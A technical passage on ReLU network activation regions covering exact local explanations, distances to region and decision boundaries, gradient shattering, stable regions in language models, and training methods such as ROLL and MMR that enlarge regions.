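
Both results follow from the local formula being exact inside the ball of radius d_B around the input. In the first, the formula's nearest decision boundary lies inside the ball, so it is a real boundary of the network. Any closer boundary would also lie inside the ball and would therefore appear in the formula. In the second, the formula has no decision boundary inside the ball, so the network has none there either.

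In the worked example, suppose the prediction changes when the output falls below 0.12. The local formula 6x₂ − 3.3 reaches 0.12 at x₂ = 0.57, which is 0.03 from the input (1.0, 0.6). This is less than the region's radius of 0.05, so the formula still holds there and 0.03 is the exact distance to the change in prediction.

Now suppose the prediction changes when the output rises above 3. The local formula reaches 3 at x₂ = 1.05, a distance of 0.45. This is more than the radius, so the lemma guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within 0.05. The true distance is 0.453, because the gate of z₂ switches before the straight path upwards reaches x₂ = 1.05, and the nearest point where the output reaches 3 is (1.05, 1.05). The local formula therefore gives almost the right distance, but the guarantee covers only about a ninth of it.

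#### How often the lemma settles the question

In ordinary networks, the region boundary is almost always at least as close to the input as the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues measured how often the lemma gives the exact ℓ2 distance for test images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. The fully connected networks all have 1,024 hidden units, in either one layer or ten.

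| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.37% | 1.12% |
| Ten hidden layers | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On MNIST, 0.02% is two images out of 10,000. Croce and colleagues conclude that the regions of ordinarily trained networks are too small to give meaningful guarantees, and they use the lemma to design a training method that enlarges the regions.

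They also tried to extend the lemma's guarantee by searching neighbouring regions. When the region boundary is closer than the decision boundary, they switch the nearest gate, calculate the formula on the other side and look for a decision boundary there. The guaranteed distance then extends to the next hyperplane, and the search repeats. They searched at most five neighbours. In an MNIST network that they had already trained for larger regions, the search raised the average guaranteed distance from 0.22 to 0.29. A different method, which bounds the outputs over many regions at once, guaranteed 0.69 for the same network.

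The true distances to a different prediction are much larger than the radii. For the ordinary MNIST network with one hidden layer, the average distance is between 0.34, a proven lower bound, and 0.98, the average size of the changes that an attack needed. Under the 1/N rule, a network this size should have a mean radius of about 0.001. The decision boundary is therefore several hundred times farther away than the region boundary, and the nearest input with a different prediction is usually outside the region.

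*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that, for an MNIST network with 98.28% accuracy, 956 of 1,000 test images keep their prediction even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 1 in either direction (an ℓ∞ bound of 1), and 721 do when the bound is 2. These units must be grey levels, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a change of 1 could turn any image into any other.

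## How the explanation changes beyond the boundary

Most of the input changes that an explanation needs to cover take the input out of its activation region. The formula at x is then no longer guaranteed to be exact, but it can still be useful, because its error starts at zero on the boundary and grows at a rate that depends on which gates have switched.

### What one switched gate changes

Suppose a single gate switches, in a unit with pre-activation z and gradient w. Let v be the unit's effect, the rate at which the network's output changes with the unit's output while all later gates stay fixed. The unit contributes vz to the network's output when its gate is on and nothing when it is off, so the formulas on the two sides of the boundary differ by exactly vz. On the boundary, z is zero and the formulas agree, so the network's output is continuous.

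The matrix A jumps at the boundary, gaining the product of v and w when the gate turns on and losing it when the gate turns off. If the network has several outputs, v is a column containing the gate's effect on each output. The product is then a matrix whose rows are all multiples of w, so it has rank one. In a digit classifier, switching one gate changes the explanation of every class by the same pattern of pixel weights, scaled by the gate's effect on that class.

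In the worked example, the activation region of (1.0, 0.6) has A = (0, 6) and b = −3.3. Its three neighbours have these formulas:

| Gate that switches | Effect v | Gradient w | New A | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ turns off | 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| u₂ turns on | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 6) | −5.8 |
| z₂ turns off | −3 | (1, −1) | (3, 3) | −3.3 |

When u₁ turns off, neither input has any effect. When u₂ turns on, x₂ keeps its coefficient and the coefficient of x₁ rises from 0 to 2. When z₂ turns off, the inputs become equally important. Both v and w are available at x, so one can work out before the gate switches how the explanation will change.

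When a move crosses one boundary, the old formula's error is the distance travelled past it times the error in the slope. Lowering x₂ by 0.1 takes the input to (1.0, 0.5), where the network returns 0 and the formula predicts −0.3. The last 0.05 of that move is past the boundary, where the slope is wrong by 6, so the error is 0.3. Raising x₁ to 1.35 gives an output of 0.5, while the formula predicts 0.3. That move goes 0.1 past the boundary of u₂, where the slope is wrong by only 2, so the error is 0.2.

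Both times the network's output is higher than the prediction, because both units have positive effects. The graph of a ReLU bends upwards at zero, so a unit with a positive effect bends the output upwards when its gate switches, whether the gate turns on or off. A unit with a negative effect, such as z₂, bends the output downwards. Moving from (1.0, 0.6) to (1.0, 1.1) turns z₂ off, and the network returns 3.0 where the formula predicts 3.3.

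Along a straight path, each gate that switches contributes an error equal to the change in slope it causes times the distance travelled since it switched. When many gates switch, these errors partly cancel because units with positive and negative effects contribute errors of opposite sign.

The matrix changes in the same additive way. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, write the difference between the gradients at two inputs as a sum over layers. For two hidden layers, with gate matrices D₁ and D₂ at the first input and D₁′ and D₂′ at the second, the sum is

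A′ − A = W₃D₂W₂(D₁′ − D₁)W₁ + W₃(D₂′ − D₂)W₂D₁′W₁

The differences in brackets are zero except where a gate has switched, so each switched gate contributes one rank-one term. The first term uses the later layers' gates at the first input, and the second term uses the earlier layer's gates at the second input. If only one gate has switched, the sum reduces to the product of v and w.

### The tolerance radius

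A small error is acceptable for many uses. For these, the relevant distance is the tolerance radius, the largest distance up to which the formula predicts the output within a stated error.

In the example, the worst direction is straight down, where the error grows by 6 for each unit of distance beyond 0.05. An allowed error of 0.3 gives a tolerance radius of 0.10, twice the exact radius. That allowance is generous, since it equals the output at (1.0, 0.6). If the allowed error is a tenth of the output, or 0.03, the tolerance radius is 0.055. The formula's error grows quickly here because the nearest gate belongs to the unit with the largest effect. If that unit had an effect of 0.03 instead of 3, an allowed error of 0.03 would give a tolerance radius of 0.55, provided no other gate switched first.

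Bartlett and colleagues bound this error using a general inequality based on how much the gradient changes. If the difference between the gradient at x and the gradient at any point within a distance r of x has length at most η, then the formula's error within that distance is at most ηr. Within 0.1 of (1.0, 0.6), the gradient changes by up to 6, which gives a bound of 0.6. The true error is half of that because the gradient doesn't change over the first half of the distance.

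The output can stay close to the prediction even when the gradient changes a lot, if the changes cancel along the path. So there are two things to measure beyond the boundary: how well the formula still predicts the output, and whether the explanation stays the same. The second is the stricter test, and most of the evidence is about it.

### Why hundreds of switched gates can matter little

The effect of many switched gates is easy to calculate in a random network with one hidden layer. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study such networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (the second layer in the title is the output layer). Each of the k hidden units has no bias, a random weight vector w of length about 1, and an output weight of 1/√k with a random sign. The gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, each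 multiplied by its unit's output weight.

Without biases, each unit's boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. If the input rotates by an angle t, a randomly oriented hyperplane separates the original input from the rotated one with probability t/π, so a fraction t/π of the gates switches.

The similarity of the two gradients follows from the units that are active at both inputs. When the gradients are multiplied together, the random signs make the products of different units average out to zero, and only the products of units with themselves remain. Half of the units are active at each input, and a fraction ½(1 − t/π) is active at both. Dividing the second number by the first gives

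cosine similarity ≈ 1 − t/π

when the hidden layer is wide and the input has many dimensions.

A perturbation at right angles to the input, with a tenth of its length, turns the input by about 0.1 radians. About 3% of the gates switch, and the cosine similarity between the original and new explanations is about 0.97. With 10,000 hidden units and 784 inputs, about 317 gates switch. The input has a length of 28 in this model, so it has moved 2.8, which is about 22,000 times the mean radius that the independent-gates model gives for a network of this size. The original formula stopped being exact almost immediately, but the explanation still points in nearly the same direction.

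This is because the rank-one terms point in unrelated directions and have random signs. Each has a length of 0.01, and 317 of them add up to a vector of length about 0.18, compared with 0.71 for the whole gradient. If they all pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of 3.17, more than four times that of the gradient.

Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about 25% of their length. In the same model, the formula's prediction of the output is typically off by about 0.015, which is 2% of the size of a typical output but a fifth of the typical change that the perturbation causes. The error is better judged against the change, because the explanation is supposed to describe how the output responds to changes.

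### Theorems about near-linearity

These calculations compare two fixed inputs. Bubeck and colleagues prove a much stronger claim for their random network, that the gradient stays nearly constant over a whole ball around the input, even in directions chosen after seeing the weights. The proof requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than the number of inputs d, and its width to grow more slowly than roughly exp(d^0.24).

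A ReLU network behaves differently at three scales around an input of length √d. Over distances comparable to the length of the input, the function it computes may be complicated. Over much shorter distances, the function is essentially linear. At a microscopic scale, with distances much smaller than 1, the gradient jumps at each gate and has no smooth approximation. Each jump is tiny compared with the gradient, so the function is still nearly linear at the middle scale.

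Bartlett and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks with independent normal weights and no biases. Fix the number of hidden layers, ℓ. With high probability, the gradient at x has a length of at least 1/2^(ℓ+1), and within a ball around x it changes by an amount that tends to zero as the widths grow. The ball has radius

R = √d_min / (ℓ log d_max)^(80ℓ)

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest of the layer widths and the number of inputs. "Large" is a relative term here. The ball is a vanishing fraction of the length of the input, but it is far larger than the step needed to change the sign of the output.

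The proof requires that

d_min ≥ (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) · log(1/δ)

where δ is the probability of failure and C is an unspecified constant. In the limit this is mild, because any power of a logarithm eventually falls behind the width itself. For actual networks it is absurd. Even if C were 1 and the factor with δ were ignored, a network with two hidden layers of equal width would need about 10^1,890 units in each. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any network that anyone could build. It shows that near-linearity is possible in principle with several layers, and the condition may say more about the proof technique than about where near-linearity begins.

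Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on the width and allow many other activation functions, but they prove near-linearity only along the gradient direction. That was enough for their purpose but is of limited use for explanations, because a formula that predicts the output well along one direction could still have wrong coefficients for every change at right angles to it.

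All three groups were studying why small changes can fool networks, and they attributed it to near-linearity. If the output has a size of about 1 and the gradient has a length of about 1 and barely changes, then a step of length about 1 along the gradient flips the sign of the output. The input is √d times longer than that step, so the change is relatively small. When the local formula stays accurate over this distance, the explanation holds farther from the input, but the network is also easier to fool.

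The theorems apply only to networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves near-linearity. The theorems also require the depth to stay fixed as the widths grow. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth grows as a power of the number of inputs, the output of a random network is essentially constant.

### Shattered gradients in deep networks

Gradients also lose their similarity faster in deeper networks. In a wide random network without biases, each hidden layer multiplies the cosine similarity between the gradients by 1 − t/π, where t is the angle between the two inputs as they reach that layer. This angle shrinks slowly from layer to layer, so later layers still reduce the similarity. For the 10% perturbation, the similarity is 0.97 with one hidden layer and about 0.5 with 24.

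Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proved a more drastic result for inputs that are further apart. They call a pair of inputs typical if each activates half of the units in every layer and a quarter of the units are active for both, as expected if an independent coin toss decided whether each unit was active for each input. For such pairs, the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. With 24 layers, the correlation is about 0.00000006.

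Their proof works by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active units, and random weights make the contributions of different paths uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through paths that are active for both. At each layer, half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. This corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees at each layer in the formula above.

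Balduzzi and colleagues built random networks with a single input and 200 units in each hidden layer, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated. The points were only 0.016 apart, which suggests that shattering can affect even inputs that are close together, although a network with one input is a special case.

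With batch normalisation, gates behave like coin tosses on average, as the theorem assumes. Without it, the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth, and many units end up always on or always off. Such units create no boundaries near the data, so the network is closer to linear but makes less use of its nonlinear units.

Gradients shatter less in residual networks, whose shortcuts carry signals past layers. Without batch normalisation, the correlation is (3/4)^L for L layers, or about 0.001 for 24 layers. With batch normalisation, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L, and scaling down what each layer adds to the shortcut slows the decline further. For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues' model predicts a correlation of 0.1 without this scaling and 0.7 when each layer's contribution is multiplied by 0.1.

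The theorem covers networks at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorem doesn't contradict the near-linearity theorems, because those keep the depth fixed and compare nearby inputs. But the reassuring figure of 0.97 comes from a shallow network, and the theorem implies that architecture can matter as much as the number of switched gates.

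### Exact measurements along a line

Measurements are needed to tell whether trained networks are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a network's function along a straight line between two inputs. It passes the line through the network one layer at a time. A layer's weights map a straight segment to another straight segment, and the ReLU then bends the segment wherever one of its coordinates crosses zero. The algorithm cuts the segment at those points and passes each part to the next layer. This often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, because a line is much simpler than a region with hundreds of dimensions.

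Sotoudeh and Thakur tested Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which is that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. They perturbed images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient at the original image. If the network were linear over that distance, no boundary would lie between the original and the altered image.

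Lines towards adversarial images crossed many pieces, and more per unit of distance than lines in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10.

Hundreds of linear pieces can have almost the same slope, so the number of pieces does not show how much the explanation changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the line, weighting the pieces by length. The mean error was more than 250%. If this error is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the original one, the gradients along the line must on average be at least 1.5 times as long as the original, because two gradients of equal length can differ by at most 200%.

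Images whose original gradient is close to zero can inflate an average of relative errors. Also, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the training loss, which can grow quickly as a confident prediction weakens, even if no gate switches. If the comparison used that gradient, some of the 250% comes from the loss function and not from the gates. The result is still hard to reconcile with near-linearity, at least in directions that lead to a different prediction. Anyone who used the original explanation to predict the effect of a change in one of those directions would be badly misled.

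Sotoudeh and Thakur's results for integrated gradients are more encouraging. This method averages the gradient along the line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. It therefore combines the formulas of all the regions the line crosses. Sotoudeh and Thakur calculated the average exactly for three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, then counted how many evenly spaced samples were needed to estimate it to within 5%.

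| Network | Pieces on the line, on average | Samples needed, simple sum | Samples needed, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

These figures leave out the images that needed more than 1,000 samples. For the rest, visiting a small fraction of the pieces is enough, so an average over many regions can be stable and quick to estimate even where the individual formulas are neither. This doesn't prove that neighbouring pieces are alike, because a sample of unrelated gradients would also settle on the right average eventually. The usual rule is to stop sampling when the contributions add up to roughly the change in the output, but this did worse, leaving errors of 24 to 45%.

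### Gradient changes in a residual network

Lee and colleagues measured how much explanations change under perturbations too small to see. They tested the 18-layer residual network they had trained on colour photographs, using 1,024 test images and allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/256. They computed the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the gradients of the correct class's score before and after the change.

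Lee and colleagues estimated the average difference from 8,000 random perturbations of each image. The worst case was harder to find. The usual search follows a derivative, but the gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each region, so the gradient's own derivative is zero there and gives no direction to follow. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful candidates.

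For the ordinarily trained network, the median image's explanation changed by an average of 777 under random noise and by 1,118 under the worst perturbation the search found. Random noise therefore had about 70% as much effect, which is surprisingly high, though the true worst case may be larger than the search found.

Lee and colleagues do not compare these numbers with the size of the original gradients, so they don't say what share of the explanation changed. Multiplying an ℓ1 difference by 8/256 gives the most that two formulas can differ on the effect of a further change within the same budget. For 777, this is about 24 units of the class score. In a softmax, a lead of 5 units already means odds of about 150 to 1. So the explanations of two photographs that look the same can give very different predictions for the same small change, if the change is chosen to maximize the difference.

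The predictions were far more stable. Of the 1,024 images altered to distort the gradient, only 42 received a different label. A stable prediction is poor evidence that its explanation is stable, because the prediction depends on the accumulated effect of the gradient along the path, where changes can cancel, while the explanation depends only on the gradient at one point.

### Similarity between neighbouring regions

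Zhang and Wu reached a more favourable conclusion about their digit networks, which had three layers of 1,024 units. From each of 1,000 test images, they moved up to 0.2 in 100 random directions and recorded every distinct region they met. In each region they calculated the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores and its cosine similarity with the same gradient at the image. The similarities were high, though slightly lower with batch normalisation. Zhang and Wu take this as a sign that the networks behave linearly.

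The test was easy, however. The distance of 0.2 is less than 1% of the length of a typical image on the pixel scale used, and under the independent-gates model it would switch only about seven of the 3,072 gates. It would be surprising if seven rank-one changes out of thousands had reversed the explanation. The test also used only directions along which the formula at the image predicts no change in any class score. This excludes the directions that fool a network, which Sotoudeh and Thakur found cross more boundaries than random ones.

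The measurements on trained networks are therefore reasonably consistent. The explanation changes little just outside the activation region, because few gates have switched. Over the larger distances that matter for adversarial examples, it can change so much that it no longer resembles the original. The distance at which this transition occurs has to be measured for each network, and it cannot be derived from the random-network theorems.

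### Plateaus and jumps in language models

Many language models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU, so a local formula is usually exact only at a single input. We can still use a tolerance radius for these models and count how many gates change sign as an input moves.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied language models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A language model represents each word or word fragment of a prompt by a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. They recorded this list for two prompts, at the last position after the first layer, and replaced it with blends of the two versions in 50 steps. At each step they measured how far the output after the last layer had moved.

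When two prompts had different continuations, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. This happened with "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very". For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely responds "stable regions".

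They then compared the signs of the last layer's gates at the two ends of the path in the smallest Qwen2 model. Hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates had changed sign, although the output typically made only one jump. This count understates the number of crossings because it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that switched and switched back. It also covers the whole path, so it doesn't show how many gates switched on the plateaus and how many during the jump. If a substantial share switched on the plateaus, most gate changes in these models have little effect on the output.

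Training seems to create this pattern. In randomly initialised models, the output changed almost linearly along the path, as expected from the theorems about random ReLU networks. The jumps appeared during training and were sharper in models that were larger or had trained for longer. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several other model families, with Gemma as a notable exception. They describe their evidence on the size of stable regions as indirect.

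A local linear approximation made on a plateau can remain accurate while many gates change sign, because it correctly predicts that the output will hardly change. But it doesn't show the jump further along, where the model's prediction changes.

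## Training for larger regions

The radius depends on the weights, so training can try to increase it. Lee and colleagues start from the most direct objective, which adds this term to the usual loss for each training example:

−λ · min |z| / ‖∇z‖₂

The minimum runs over all hidden units and is the ℓ2 radius. The number λ sets how much region size counts relative to accuracy.

This objective is hard to optimise because only the nearest unit affects the minimum for each example, and because the ratio can grow without limit as a gradient shrinks towards zero. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the objective with a smoother loss.

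### From the radius to a usable loss

They first use the fact that rescaling a unit changes neither the network's function nor the radius. If no pre-activation is zero on the training data, one can divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by its smallest absolute pre-activation over the data, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Every |z| is then at least 1, so the radius is at least 1 divided by the length of the longest gradient. Shortening the gradients raises this lower bound.

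They then replace the reciprocal with the squared length, and the strict requirement that |z| be at least 1 with a penalty for falling short. Each unit contributes

‖∇z‖₂² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|)

where C weighs the second part against the first. Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, use the same kind of penalty. Here there are no classes, and it doesn't matter on which side of a unit's hyperplane an image lies, as long as it is far away.

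With C = 1, the units z₁, z₂, u₁ and u₂ of the worked example contribute 2.4, 2.6, 4.9 and 4.5 to the loss at (1.0, 0.6). The largest contribution comes from u₁, which has the nearest hyperplane. Ranking units by loss won't always give the same order as ranking them by distance, because rescaling a unit changes its loss but not the distance to its hyperplane.

Penalising only the worst unit has little effect in a large network, where many other hyperplanes are almost as close. The final loss, ROLL ("robust local linearity"), therefore averages over a chosen percentage of the worst units. For the digit networks they report, Lee and colleagues average over all units, which avoids sorting them. Gradient lengths in different layers are strongly correlated, so shortening some gradients tends to shorten the rest.

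Averaging over all units also makes it possible to estimate the loss with less computation. A squared gradient length is a sum over input coordinates, so one can pick a few coordinates at random and scale up the sum of all units' squared derivatives with respect to them. The estimate is correct on average, which would not be true for a maximum or an unsquared length. Each sampled coordinate adds one forward pass through the gate-frozen network. With 3 of MNIST's 784 coordinates, a training step took about 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.027 for the full loss and 0.0013 for ordinary training. Accuracy and ℓ2 radii were comparable to the full loss's.

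### Larger regions around digits

| Training | Accuracy | Median ℓ1 radius | Median ℓ2 radius | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median ℓ2 radius grows about 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold when accuracy falls by one percentage point. That drop increases the number of errors by about half, from roughly 200 to 300. The ℓ1 radius grows less, by factors of 10 and 30, which suggests that the gradients of the nearest units now depend on fewer pixels.

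Relative to their median, the radii vary as widely as before. In the first ROLL network the ℓ2 quartiles are 0.0037 and 0.0182, and an exponential distribution with the same median would give 0.0038 and 0.0184. Training has stretched the whole distribution, so some images still lie very close to a boundary.

For the median image, any single pixel can change by 13 grey levels (0.0039 each) in the first ROLL network, or 40 in the second, without switching a gate. If the ℓ1 radii are also exponentially distributed, the share of images where a one-level change to some pixel can switch a gate falls from about 40% to 5% in the first network and 2% in the second.

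Changing every pixel by one level is harder to cover, because the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.11, which is 12 times the median radius of the first ROLL network and almost 4 times that of the second. Under the model with independent gates, such a change with random signs would switch a gate in the first network only about one time in nine. But the ℓ2 radius doesn't rule out a switch under a less favourable combination of signs.

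Lee and colleagues also enlarged the regions in their speaker-identification network. The regions' median ℓ2 radius rose from 0.000061 to 0.000207 at the same accuracy, and to 0.00125 with accuracy one point lower. However, they tuned the loss on the test recordings, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

### Little change for photographs

The gains were much smaller for the 18-layer residual network, which Lee and colleagues trained on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. They estimated the loss from 360 of the 268,203 input coordinates. They set λ to 0.001, compared with 2 for the digit networks, because it was the largest value that did not clearly reduce accuracy in their preliminary runs.

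They could not compute radii, so they measured gradient distortion, the ℓ1 change in the explanation when each colour value moves by up to 8/256. Training for larger regions lowered the median distortion by about 6%, from 777 to 732 under random noise and from 1,118 to 1,047 under the worst perturbation found. Distortion for the most affected image fell more, from 5,474 to 3,883. Accuracy stayed at about 81%.

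Lee and colleagues conclude that ROLL makes gradients more stable. A 6% reduction is weak evidence for this. ROLL penalises large gradients in the hidden units, so the explanations may have become slightly smaller without becoming more stable.

Larger regions might not have helped much on this test. If the 1/N rule holds for this network, its regions ordinarily have a radius below a millionth, while the random noise has a length of about 9. Even with a radius 50 times larger, nearly every perturbed photograph would fall outside the original region.

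### Moving the decision boundary as well

Croce and colleagues want large regions in order to prove that small changes cannot alter a prediction. Their penalty, the maximum margin regulariser (MMR), is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

where d_B is the radius and d_D is the distance to the decision boundary of the local formula. They count d_D as negative for a misclassified image, so that training always pushes such images towards the correct side. The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances. Once an image exceeds both targets its penalty is zero, so the loss offers no reward for ever-larger regions.

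In practice they average the first term over many nearby hyperplanes, starting with those of the closest 10% of hidden units and ending with those of the closest 2%. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they keep the actual distances in the loss.

Their digit networks have large regions. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the region around an image guarantees that the prediction won't change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.22 on average. The average distance to the region's boundary must be at least as large, counting only valid pixel values. Changing every pixel by two grey levels moves an image by about 0.22, so on average these regions cover any one-level change to the whole image.

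The test error was 1.51%, compared with 1.59% under ordinary training, so larger regions need not reduce accuracy on digits. Lee and colleagues, however, lost a percentage point of accuracy to reach a mean radius of about 0.04. The two groups used different architectures and training schedules, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the loss function.

MMR also increased the share of images for which the lemma on region and decision boundaries gives the exact distance to a different prediction. For fully connected networks with one hidden layer, this share rose from 1.12% to 99.97% on traffic signs and from 0.37% to 11.22% on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.02% to 0.20% on MNIST. For convolutional networks, the share stayed below 0.1% on all three datasets.

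The next table covers convolutional networks under ℓ∞ attacks. The first number in each cell is the error on unaltered images, and the second is the best proven upper bound on the error under attack.

| Training | MNIST, budget 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% / 100% | 9.5% / 100% | 24.6% / 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.8% / 100% | 11.5% / 73.0% | 27.0% / 88.5% |
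| MMR | 1.7% / 6.0% | 14.5% / 33.6% | 34.6% / 61.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 1.2% / 3.6% | 14.5% / 30.7% | 35.4% / 54.2% |

Training for larger regions greatly improves the guarantees, but it lowers accuracy more on harder tasks, by less than one percentage point on digits and about ten on CIFAR-10.

The region term mainly makes robustness easier to prove. When Croce and colleagues left it out and penalised only closeness to the decision boundary, the average distance they could guarantee for the one-layer digit network fell from 0.69 to 0.35. Both figures come from a stronger method that covers many regions at once. The average size of a successful attack was 1.69 with or without the term. Larger regions also leave fewer gates that can switch within the perturbation budget. Checking 1,000 digits took 35 to 79 minutes with MMR, compared with almost 2,000 minutes for an ordinary network.

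### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has no term for gates, but it does affect them. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that one version of it amounts to penalising the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch an input change. Inside an activation region, the most damaging change of a given size is the one that A stretches most, so training against it reduces the stretch. This reasoning is only approximate once the change takes the input outside the region.

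Reducing the stretch doesn't necessarily remove boundaries, because Patel and Montúfar's bound holds in only one direction, and a flat function can still have many boundaries.

The measurements nevertheless suggest larger regions. Roth and colleagues find that adversarially trained networks are significantly more linear around data than ordinary ones, and that their activation regions are larger there but not away from data. Sotoudeh and Thakur find significantly less nonlinearity in networks trained with DiffAI, a related method that trains on guaranteed output bounds for whole neighbourhoods of inputs.

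The effect is too small to make ordinary verification easy. The adversarially trained digit network in the table above is the most accurate of the four, but the verifiers could not guarantee its predictions any better than those of the ordinary network. Croce and colleagues write that adversarial training almost never improves the ℓ2 distances they can guarantee, although in their tables these distances increase for seven of ten networks, by at most 0.10.

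### Region seeding

In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) aim for smaller regions, arguing that more regions near the data let a network fit finer distinctions. Their penalty pulls pre-activations towards zero, whereas ROLL pushes them away from it. For each layer, the penalty is the ℓ2 norm of the pre-activations divided by the number of units. In their small experiments, they weight earlier layers more heavily and reduce the penalty linearly to zero over training.

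They prove that a unit's hyperplane cuts a small neighbourhood of an input if the unit's pre-activation is small enough relative to its gradient, and that, barring coincidences, each additional cut creates at least one more region. The comparison with the gradient matters because training could otherwise satisfy the penalty by shrinking a unit's weights without moving its hyperplane.

Wei and colleagues tested seeding on networks with two inputs, where they could count every region. Seeding produced more regions, moved hyperplanes closer to the data, and raised accuracy through most of training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, four architectures learned faster at first with seeding and ended with similar or slightly better accuracy.

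Extra regions are a doubtful explanation for the ImageNet results, because Wei and colleagues did not count regions in those experiments. One of the four networks, a vision transformer, has smooth activations and therefore no affine regions, yet it showed the same early gain. Wei and colleagues do not attribute that gain to regions, and whatever caused it may also have helped the other three networks.

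### Whether larger regions give better explanations

A larger region makes an explanation valid for more inputs, but the network may also have become cruder. In Lee and colleagues' 97% network, some visually similar 1s and 7s lie in the same region and therefore share one exact formula. The network tells these images apart only by a weighted sum of pixels, and the pixel weights for the "7" score are the same for both. In the 98% ROLL network, images that share a region always have the same label.

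A linear classifier is the extreme case, with one region and the same explanation for every input, so region size alone is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Even in the 97% network, most test images have their own formula, so the gain in shared explanations is modest.

Croce and colleagues plot the gradient of the training loss for several images and find that MMR networks have sparser gradients, which follow the digits more closely and respond less to the background of traffic signs. But adversarial training without a region term has a similar effect, so larger regions may not be the cause. A sparse gradient is also no more exact than a noisy one, since each describes its own network perfectly. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested whether the new explanations helped people understand or predict a network better.

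These methods also change the network being explained. Suppose a bank already uses a credit model with tiny regions and trains a second one with ROLL. Even if the two models agree on every past applicant, they have different weights and can rely on different features. The second model's formulas hold over a wider range of applications, but they do not explain why the first model rejected someone. To benefit from them, the bank would have to replace the first model, and they would explain only the new model's decisions.

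## Whether a small region undermines an exact explanation

Anyone who has to explain an existing network must accept its regions as they are. The sceptical case against exact formulas for such a network has four steps:

1. The guarantee covers only inputs inside the activation region of x.
2. That region excludes most of the changes that people care about.
3. People use the explanation to judge what such changes would do.
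4. Exactness therefore gives no reason to trust the explanation for that use.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so a defender of exact formulas has to reject at least one of them.

### Accuracy without a guarantee

Premise 1 concerns a guarantee, but a formula can be accurate without one. In the trained networks described earlier, explanations changed little just outside the region but could become unrecognizable over the distances that matter for adversarial examples. A user who relies on the formula outside the region needs a separate measurement of its error for that network and that kind of input change.

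Once the case for an exact explanation rests on measured error, however, exactness at x is no longer an advantage, because an approximate formula fitted over a wider area may have a smaller error there. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) measured how far from an input two popular kinds of explanation, LIME and SHAP, stay within a set error. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, usually matched the model exactly at the input. LIME often did not, but its explanations typically held over a much wider range.

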